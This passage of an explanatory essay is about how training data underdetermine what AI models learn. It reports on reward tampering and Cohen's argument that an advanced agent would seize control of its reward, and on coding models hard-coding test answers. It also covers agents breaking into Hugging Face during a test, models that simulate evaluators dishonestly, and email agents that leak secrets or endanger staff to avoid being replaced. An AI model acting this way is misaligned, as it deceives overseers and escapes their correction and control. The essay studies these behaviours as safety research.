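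Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. In one question, juice box B cost 9 dollars, box C cost 11, and the model had to find the difference. Its written reasoning arrived at 2 dollars, which was option D, and it then answered A. Mishra and colleagues counted cases where the reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. These are the percentages according to another language model that acted as judge:

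| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Always-A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |

A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave only 19% for the 3B model after always-A training. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods showed a large increase.

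The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, the 1.5B model chose A 77% of the time after always-A training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Given a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer option A rather than violence. Most of the larger models almost never chose killing in either position.

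The last column of the table shows the results after 200 more training steps with shuffled options. The 3B model went back to choosing the answer its reasoning supported, but the 1.5B model recovered only partly. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects, and it still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. This may be because the extra training consisted entirely of maths problems, so "solve maths problems and choose A elsewhere" would have earned the same reward as "solve every problem". Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that a model can appear unbiased on the kind of question used to retrain it and still be biased on others.

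### Which policy gains ground

In the position experiment, the two goals earned the same reward only for a model that never makes mistakes. If a model solves 82% of problems, trying to solve them earns the reward for correctness 82% of the time, while choosing A earns it every time. Training therefore favours the shortcut, even though the reward function is correct. This might partly explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut, since models that solve more problems gain less extra reward from it.

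Training can favour one policy even when two earn exactly the same. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, consider an idealised model that follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Let $r_i$ be the average reward of that policy and $J=\sum_i w_ir_i$ the average reward of the whole mixture. Gradient ascent raises $\eta_i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i-J)$. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward $r^*$, the ratio of their probabilities changes according to

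$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}=(w_1-w_2)(r^*-J).$$

The policy that starts ahead increases its lead as long as some worse policy keeps $J$ below $r^*$. In the emerald example, by contrast, evidence that fitted "green" and "grue" equally well left the odds between them unchanged.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model with a version of "grue". They trained it to imitate three policies, which answer questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse any with a later label. The underlying questions were the same for every year. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 and then for 2026 improved the model's accuracy on each year in turn, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The model refused questions from 2027, which is unsurprising because all three policies did too. The researchers stress that the set-up is artificial, but it shows that good performance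 on every year in training need not carry over to the next.

### From mazes to large models

The maze agents and the language models both did something definite when their rewards did not settle the choice, and their training can partly explain what they did. This is decent evidence that training history matters for larger systems too, but much weaker evidence about what those systems will pursue.

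The preference for shapes over colours probably comes from the type of image network Brown and Young used, and it has no obvious counterpart in text. Their method also depends on knowing every relevant feature in advance and on adding up the values of an object's features. A maze object has two features, but nobody has a complete list of features for the situations a language model has to handle. A language model also learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone rewards it, which is very different from training for 3 million steps to find a red cross. Even within the mazes, Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random starting point, so they could not measure how much chance affected its preferences.

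Large models are also harder to test than maze agents, which cannot tell that they are in an experiment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model's choices in a test may then be a poor guide to its choices elsewhere, even if a set of scores fits the test choices well.

The position experiment is closer to the systems people use, but its largest model has 14 billion parameters, and engineers would rarely put every correct answer in the same place. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered almost completely, so size alone did not determine the outcome. A more convincing test would be to train language models through several known stages and predict their choices before running them. Brown and Young leave other kinds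 of network and longer training histories to future work.

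## Whether a signal stands for the fact or for its measurement

In the maze and position experiments, the researchers deliberately made two goals earn the same reward. When people supply the labels or rewards, this happens without anyone arranging it, because the rule "predict whatever the labelling process will output" is always a rival to the intended one. A learner that adopts this rule predicts what the labellers would write about a photograph rather than whether it shows a cow.

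### When labellers make mistakes

Suppose people label 10,000 photographs "cow" or "not cow", and 200 of them show a brown horse at dusk. The labellers mistake all 200 horses for cows and get everything else right. The rule "the photograph shows a cow" then matches 9,800 of the labels, while "people would call it a cow" matches all 10,000. A learner trained to match the labels will do better if it copies the labellers' mistake.

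A preference for simple rules may not prevent this. "Shows a cow" is presumably shorter to describe, because its rival has to include the labellers' blind spot. But a learner that keeps the shorter rule also has to record which labels are exceptions to it. If a fraction $q$ of $n$ labels are exceptions, recording them takes about

$$n\left[q\log_2\frac{1}{q}+(1-q)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}\right]$$

bits. For 10,000 labels and $q=0.02$, this is 1,414 bits. Under a description-length penalty like the one Abudy and colleagues used, "people would call it a cow" wins if the blind spot takes fewer than 1,414 bits to describe. With 100 photographs and two mistakes, the exceptions take only 14 bits, and the learner would probably treat them as slips. Collecting more labels from the same people therefore makes it more likely that the learner picks up their mistake.

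Random labelling mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If the labellers got 2% of the photographs wrong at random, nothing in a photograph would help predict which ones, so no rule a learner could find would match the labels better than "shows a cow". Occasional confusion about horses at dusk would not matter much either. If the labellers called a horse at dusk a cow 40% of the time, the best guess at their label would still be "not cow".

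If they make no mistakes in training, both rules fit the labels perfectly, and more correct labels cannot separate them. The rules differ only on photographs of brown horses at dusk, and the training set contains none.

### The box and the camera

Rewards have the same ambiguity. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes it as a confusion between a message and what it refers to. If we send an agent a large reward because something about the world pleased us, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased us.

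Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes the difficulty of deciding what is good, but something still has to convey the number to the agent. A camera therefore points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Michael Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced so far:

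- **Box:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **Camera:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper reads 1, Box predicts a reward of 0.6 and Camera predicts 1. The agent receives 1 and rejects Box.

This differs from the emerald puzzle, where the next stone could be green or blue. The paper test can have only one result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. The designers wanted the agent to believe Box, but careful investigation leads it to believe Camera.

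The designers can't easily correct this by sending another signal, because the agent receives that signal through a physical process too. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the agent can adopt the hypothesis "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which fits all the data. Complications like this lengthen the description of Camera but not of Box. Cohen would like someone to investigate whether enough of them could make an agent disregard Camera.

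### What the argument assumes

The argument that such an agent would be dangerous rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out regarding Box as vastly more plausible than Camera.
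4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its possible actions include some way to gain enough power to secure its reward permanently.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to try the paper test. Suppose the box stays at 0.6 and testing means giving up one reward. If Camera is true and nobody interferes, leaving a card that reads 1 in front of the camera raises every later reward by 0.4. An agent that gives Camera a probability of 1% and has 1,000 steps left can expect to gain $0.01\times0.4\times1{,}000=4$ from the test, more than the 0.6 it loses. With five steps left, it can expect to gain only 0.02, so it should not run the test. If it gave Camera a probability of one in a billion, 1,000 steps would be far too few to justify the test.

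The last two assumptions make the experiment catastrophic rather than merely odd. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never finish making its reward safe. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would compete with us for all the usable energy on earth. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would cause similar trouble, because people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad, so it would get more reward by behaving well.

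Cohen also describes cases where the assumptions fail. A chess program can explain its rewards with the hypothesis "I get reward for winning". Another hypothesis is that the program is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and sends out rewards, but this is so much more complicated that the program would not waste moves testing it. A short-sighted agent that maximizes only its next few rewards fails assumption 4, because each experiment uses up a large share of that short period. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates assumption 2.

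Assumption 3 matters most to the question of what a reward teaches. It is a claim about the agent's inductive bias, and past rewards cannot support it because both hypotheses fit them. De Font Reaulx argued in 2026 that we should think of reward signals as information about what is valuable, not as the valuable thing itself. That seems a sensible way to describe what designers want. But the agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse already uses its observations as information about its goal, so it cannot tell from this description alone whether that information is about the box or the camera.

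### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. By then it has aims about rubbish, and no press has ever strengthened a thought about the button. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button. The robot even has a reason not to press it, because that would train it to press buttons and stop putting rubbish away.

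Turner argues that although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it doesn't particularly favour agents that aim for reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

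Turner uses the gap between rewards and goals to argue against Cohen's conclusion. The goals "put rubbish away" and "get the button pressed" earned the same rewards, so the rewards alone give no reason to expect the robot to learn one rather than the other. Turner's argument that the robot would learn to put rubbish away depends on the order in which it learns things, and is persuasive for an agent that acquires its goals before it knows what reward is.

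Turner's argument is less persuasive for other kinds of agents. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly without building a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

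In the interview, Cohen's own answer is about an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game, it must first find out what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It may then be able to interfere with what it observes. Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained chess program might "just want to win", and says this amounts to believing that reward comes from winning. He prefers to talk about beliefs because it makes clear how strong an inductive bias the program needs. His position is compatible with Turner's if Turner is describing a robot with one settled job and Cohen is describing an agent that has to discover new jobs.

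### Language models and their graders

Large language models resemble the video game player in that they learn about rewards, tests and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. According to Turner, the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimiser is to already make decisions with reward in mind, so that training strengthens this habit. He acknowledges in his essay that he had not analysed what happens when engineers start from a pretrained language model.

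The evidence so far is hard to interpret. By 2025, language models trained to write programs quite often wrote the answers a test checked for directly into their code, instead of writing a function to compute them. This raises a model's score, but the model may be trying to get the score, or training may simply have strengthened whatever makes tests pass. However, Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a model with access to the code that calculated its reward changed that code in fewer than one trial in 500, even after training on a series of tasks rewarding milder kinds of cheating. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report concluded that when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer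 worked, not to steal the answers.

One would expect an agent that believes the equivalent of Camera to take an interest in the scorer. However, a student who cares about a subject may also study the marking scheme, because passing the exam is useful. A more informative test would follow Turner's definition and repeatedly offer a model the choice between completing a task without credit and getting credit without completing it. Reading the model's written reasoning would not be enough, since "to get a higher reward" might only mean "to do this well".

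### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model that answers questions can also learn to report either what it believes (the fact) or what people would judge to be true (the measurement). Both policies get the same marks as long as the people marking the answers judge correctly.

The non-profit Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". The task is to find a way to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check. "Latent" describes facts that the people asking the questions do not observe.

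*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl and colleagues, gives the example of a model that learns to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right.

| Code | Model that reports its belief | Model that predicts the engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious fault | faulty | faulty |
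| Fault too subtle for the engineer | faulty | correct |

If training includes only code that the engineer can judge, the two models are indistinguishable. Having the engineer also label code with subtle faults would make things worse, because training would penalise the honest model for spotting them.

### Honesty, truth and the weather

Friedl and colleagues define their terms exactly so that they can prove results about this problem. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are facts about the environment, one is the agent's answer, and one is the score that training is meant to increase.

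Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports do not include whether the sun was shining, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can make an informed guess. The developers have only the same reports, so they cannot mark an answer about sunshine by comparing it with the fact.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the answer the agent considers most likely. Let $Y$ be the variable in question, $o$ what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. Then the answer $y$ is honest if

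$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\ge\Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat y.$$

A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If the referee is rewarded for every call that a video review later shows to be correct, his best policy is still to report what he thinks most likely. Rewarding true answers can therefore encourage honest ones, at least while someone can check the answers.

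An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best policy no matter how the environment changes. Suppose the wind gauge at the weather station jams and always reads "no wind", and the agent knows this. If its score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements or from the usual conditions.

Finally, an evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would judge most likely. The evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism that marks the answers.

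### The theorem

Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that for some question, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. They prove that every robustly capable agent is dishonest in this case, because it scores higher by matching the evaluator. The labellers who mistake horses for cows at dusk make learnable mistakes.

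The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. Suppose the developers judge whether it was sunny by whether it was dry. This gives the right answer for every training report but the wrong one on a dry, foggy day. The proof compares two ways of scoring the agent, which I will call "truth" and "verdict" scoring.

1. Truth scoring gives a point for the answer that is most likely to be true. Verdict scoring gives a point for the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.
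2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers earn the points under both.
3. Take an agent that does as well as possible under verdict scoring in every environment. In training, it also does as well as possible under truth scoring, so it gets full marks.
4. On the foggy day, it answers "sunny", because that is what the evaluator would say, even if it has worked out from the temperature that there was fog.
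5. If the training strategy might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, it might produce this one.

An agent that competently pursues agreement with the evaluator when its developers wanted the truth is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect.

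Economists have designed rules that reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object each time. A language model in everyday use usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

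### What the theorem leaves possible

Because of the words "with certainty", the theorem establishes only that training may produce an evaluation simulator. The probability could be one in a million or close to 1. As with counts of fitting rules, we also need to know how likely training is to produce each agent.

Step 5 also assumes that the strategy is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, as far as the developers know, the training algorithm could produce either agent. Real algorithms have an inductive bias, and developers who understood it well enough might have good reason to expect honesty without looking inside the model. But it is unclear whether honesty is easier for a language model to learn than simulating the evaluator. A simulator needs a model of the evaluator as well as a model of the world, but a language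 model trained on human writing already has a detailed model of what people would say.

Developers can also improve the evaluator. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but could not confirm it by observation until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Better instruments would similarly let developers grade answers they currently cannot check. If the evaluator made no mistakes in any situation the agent could meet, honest answers and simulated verdicts would always agree. But Friedl and colleagues think developers are unlikely ever to be able to observe every fact they care about.

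The restriction to behaviour leaves room for feedback based on what happens inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing it with interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings. If researchers could identify a model's beliefs, they could reward it for reporting them and distinguish two models that give identical answers. But beliefs are difficult to identify for a familiar reason. Suppose researchers look for the internal pattern that separates sentences people have labelled true from those they have labelled false. If every label is correct, the pattern they find could represent either what the model believes or what it expects people to believe.

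## How descriptions change what is learned from the same labels

People who supply only labels cannot explain that they meant the animal and not the grass, but a language model can read such an explanation. Suppose a learner has seen the 1,000 photographs of cows on grass and thinks Animal is ten times as probable as Pasture. Someone then adds a note saying "The label is about the animal, wherever it is standing." A person who meant Animal might write that with probability 0.5, while a person who meant Pasture would write it only by mistake, perhaps with probability 0.001. The note therefore raises the odds in favour of Animal from 10:1 to 5,000:1, whereas another thousand photographs of cows on grass would have left them unchanged.

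The calculation assumes a learner that understands the note and acts on it. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, using descriptions ranging from one word to hundreds of millions of words.

### The name of a label

A program with no prior training learns the same thing from photographs marked "cow" as from photographs marked "1". But a language model has already learned, in pretraining, to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including many sentences about cows that are not on grass.

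In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested how much models rely on the usual meaning of a label and how much on the examples they are given. They put labelled examples in a prompt, followed by a new case for the model to label. In one test they reversed the labels, so that enthusiastic film reviews were labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". Small models mostly kept using the words in their usual sense, while the largest could follow the examples and call the next enthusiastic review "negative". In another test, the labels were meaningless names such as "foo" and "bar", and larger models again did better. Training models to follow instructions made them better at learning what "foo" meant, but it increased their reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

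The balance depends on training as well as size. Later that year, Wei and colleagues trained models on many tasks with arbitrary symbols in place of the label names, and these models became better at following reversed labels.

Reversed labels are unusual because the name contradicts every example. More often the two agree, and the name matters only for cases the examples don't cover. If 1,000 photographs are labelled "cow", the word gives a model good reason to use the same label for a cow on a beach, which the label "1" would not. But Wei's first experiments only put examples in a prompt and did not change the model's parameters, so they are weak evidence about what a model learns when it is trained on labels.

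### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Some AI companies write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how their model should behave. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example conversations in which it behaves that way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suspected that these conversations leave unclear which principle is intended, and in *Model Spec Midtraining* they added a stage called midtraining before the fine-tuning. In this stage, the model reads a large and varied collection of artificial documents that discuss the spec.

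In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like cheap and widely available things, because they like American things, or because they simply prefer those cheeses, with no wider values involved. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for America. They trained a separate Llama 3.1-8B model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese conversations.

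The two models generalised differently to questions that did not involve cheese. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from the documents alone. Li and colleagues also tested models that were trained on the documents and then on following instructions in general, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values in new areas less than the models trained on both the documents and the conversations, so the conversations contributed to the effect even though they did not mention the values.

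However, the documents stated Llama's cheese preferences as well as explaining them. The *Model Spec Midtraining* collection online includes a survey of these preferences and a review of a Monterey Jack written in Llama's name. A model trained on these documents has already learned which cheeses it is supposed to like, so the cheese conversations may have worked partly by confirming that the documents were a reliable guide to its behaviour.

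*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models from different families and found small, inconsistent effects. Of the 12 results, one for each combination of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. One model, Nemo, showed the strongest effect for affordability and none for America, while Llama showed the reverse. Li's result seems to be real, but anyone who chose another small model might have missed it.

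### Emails about being replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning used only short conversations with one question and one answer, so it included no long tasks with tools like this one.

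The spec for this experiment did discuss the underlying problem. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means, and it drew on Buddhist writing about impermanence. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same kind of conversation without the documents, including written reasoning before each answer. Baines and colleagues later tested the released models again. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices:

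| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. Most of Qwen3's improvement came from the fine-tuning, and in the second test the documents lowered the rate by only three more percentage points.

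Fine-tuning on more conversations also narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to do as well as it did without them. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations left out the reasoning, and a tenth as many when they included it. But with enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 made almost no harmful choices whether or not it was trained on the documents.

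One can think of the documents as changing the learner's prior. A prior has a lasting effect only when the data fit the rival rules equally well, as with "green" and "grue". If the documents help less as the number of conversations grows, the conversations presumably contain some evidence about how to act when threatened with replacement, and enough of them can have the same effect as the documents. Once both groups were close to zero, the test was also too easy to show any remaining difference.

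The order of training might matter too. In the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that a model should learn the spec before it has any idea of itself. Otherwise it might conclude that people want it to display certain characteristics and decide to play along. The research team replied that the cheese models were trained on the documents before they were trained to identify as Llama, but that the email experiment used finished models that already had an identity. Labels also can't distinguish playing along from sincerely adopting the spec, because both would look the same in training.

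### Rules and reasons

A company can describe how it wants a model to behave by listing rules or by giving reasons for them. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third, about as long as the second, split each rule into many more specific ones. They then gave models the same amount of training on each spec.

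Both additions reduced harmful choices in the email test. Li and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify causing harm. These are the percentages of cases in which that happened:

| Model | Rules only | With more specific rules | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20 | 12 | 2 |
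| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 2 | 0 |

A specific rule works like an additional label, since it covers a case that the general rule left unclear. A reason can also apply to cases nobody thought of. For example, if the harassment policy stated its purpose, an employee would know what to do about the one-cent bank transfers. Reasons seem to help models in a similar way, though the figures cover only one kind of bad reasoning in one family of tests.

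Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which found that examples explaining why an answer was appropriate worked better than examples giving only the right action. Reasons can therefore be useful inside the examples as well as in separate documents.

### Stories about other AIs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on the same number in which AI systems behave badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, partly through reinforcement learning.

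On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven sets of chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs scored about the same. The copy that had read about good AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. All three copies had similar average scores when they acted as agents.

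Both copies with extra reading did at least as well on every chat test as the copy without it. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaving AIs may have made the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories ended. If so, the model learned what the documents were about but not which behaviour to copy.

This is strong evidence that uplifting text about AI does not always improve a model. It is weaker evidence against Li's method, because OpenAI's documents were mostly fictional or imagined scenarios about other AI systems, whereas Li's described the model itself and gave reasons for its behaviour. OpenAI also left out safety training, so the model saw no later examples that drew on what it had read. In Li's experiments, the documents and fine-tuning worked better together than either did alone. OpenAI lists documents about a model's spec among the options it had not tried.

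A model can also lose what it learned from documents after further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model compassion for animals and tested it with 26 questions. The model's advantage on these questions disappeared after it trained on 5,000 examples of following unrelated instructions.

### Asking for clarification about 1 + 1

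Google DeepMind researchers adapted Li's method for Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than the ones Li had used. They wrote a short list of good traits, then generated documents about a Gemini that has these traits and conversations in which it shows them. They tested the model on four kinds of task that differed from the training conversations, including acting as a therapist to a client with delusions. Training on the conversations improved results on all four, some only mildly. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, and often led to further improvement when combined with the conversations.

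The researchers spent weeks without getting good results from the documents, which often damaged the model's other abilities. Their early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Evidently, learning a good description of a trait is not enough to make a model act on it.

One early failure clearly illustrates underdetermination. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so they trained it on vague requests followed by sensible questions. Afterwards, the model asked for clarification even when someone typed "What is 1+1?" All the requests in the artificial data were vague, so "always ask" fitted them as well as "ask when the request is vague". Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this kind. The researchers also suspect that a trait document works better if it explains when *not* to follow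 a trait.

### When 2% of the examples disagree

Baines and colleagues studied how well the effect of a description withstands contrary examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow the Charter, a set of rules that favours qualified crews with fewer recent jobs and never mentions cost. Another described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew, a motive they called Coin. They then trained the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

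When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed whichever one it had read about. It chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time after reading about the Charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. This repeats the cheese result in a larger model, with clearer numbers.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. The model that had read about the Charter now followed it only 13% of the time, so these few assignments had outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

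A careful reasoner should probably have changed its mind too, so this is a less severe weakness than it sounds. The 8,028 ambiguous assignments fit both motives and favour neither. The other 164 fit only Coin, so Coin fits every example and Charter fits 98% of them. Suppose the documents had made Charter a trillion times as probable as Coin, and a clerk who follows the Charter mistakenly picks the cheapest crew in one out of ten cases where the two motives disagree. Each contrary example then favours Coin by ten to one, and 12 of them are enough to bring the odds back to even.

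The main danger is that contrary examples may be mistakes that people make consistently. The labellers who took brown horses at dusk for cows were also wrong about 2% of their photographs. A written definition of "cow" would help a learner avoid this mistake only if the learner treated the definition as more reliable than the labels, and the Charter documents did not have that effect.

Baines and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in the email test. They replaced some of the good answers in the fine-tuning conversations with answers that contradicted the spec. A Qwen2.5 model that had been given the documents made harmful choices 6% of the time when none of the answers were bad, 31% when 2% were bad, and 67% when 20% were bad. Without the documents, the rate was 65% when 2% of the answers were bad. The documents therefore roughly halved the rate at that level, but did not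 keep it close to 6%.

The contrary examples had little effect on how the models talked. The model that had read about the Charter but now usually ignored it still endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. Asking the model about its values would not have revealed that its behaviour had changed.

The training method also mattered. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the ambiguous assignments, either as examples to imitate or as tasks with rewards. The description and the correct answers were the same in both cases. With imitation, reading about the Charter raised the rate of Charter choices by 34 percentage points. With rewards and no written reasoning, it raised the rate by only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, so chance may account for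 some of the differences.

### Old names for birds

Sometimes the labels come without a description, and the model has to supply its own explanation of them. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name used in the 19th century but not today. When asked about other subjects, the model often behaved as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of American states as 38.

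Betley and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. Let $D$ be the bird examples and consider three hypotheses about how the assistant should behave:

- $M$: it is a modern assistant.
- $H$: it speaks from the 19th century on every subject.
- $B$: it speaks from the 19th century about birds and is modern otherwise.

A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic names, so $P(D\mid H)$ is far greater than $P(D\mid M)$. But $H$ and $B$ predict the bird answers equally well, so the choice between them depends on their priors, as it did with emeralds. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 favours $H$ because it was trained on many texts by people from the 19th century and none by people who write as if they were from that century only when naming birds. They offer this explanation after the fact and doubt that anyone could easily have predicted the result from the examples.

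This case closely resembles "grue", but the practical lesson is different. A prior that favours broad, coherent explanations helps only when the intended rule is also broad. With "grue", the more natural continuation, "green", is also the right one. Speaking from the 19th century everywhere is arguably more natural than doing so only for birds, but it is not what someone who wanted a list of old bird names intended.

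In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the kindly aims of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt stated that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous aims of the Terminator in that film. None of the training examples had mentioned 1984. The model's pretraining data included material about the films, and the model apparently used the story to fill in what the examples left out.

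### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns an unwanted explanation for its labels, engineers can try to provide a better one. In inoculation prompting, they keep the outputs the same but add an instruction to the training prompts that accounts for the behaviour they do not want the model to carry over. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

Daniel Tan and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained in the ordinary way learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but answered in English once the instruction was removed.

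The reasoning about birds helps explain why. If the prompt asks for Spanish, a model that normally speaks English would answer in Spanish anyway, so the Spanish is no longer evidence that its normal behaviour should change. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so the model still has to learn those. In the bird experiment, one could ask the model during training to name a species as a Victorian naturalist would. The answers would then fit $M$ about as well as $H$, so training would do little to make the model act as if it were in the 19th century.

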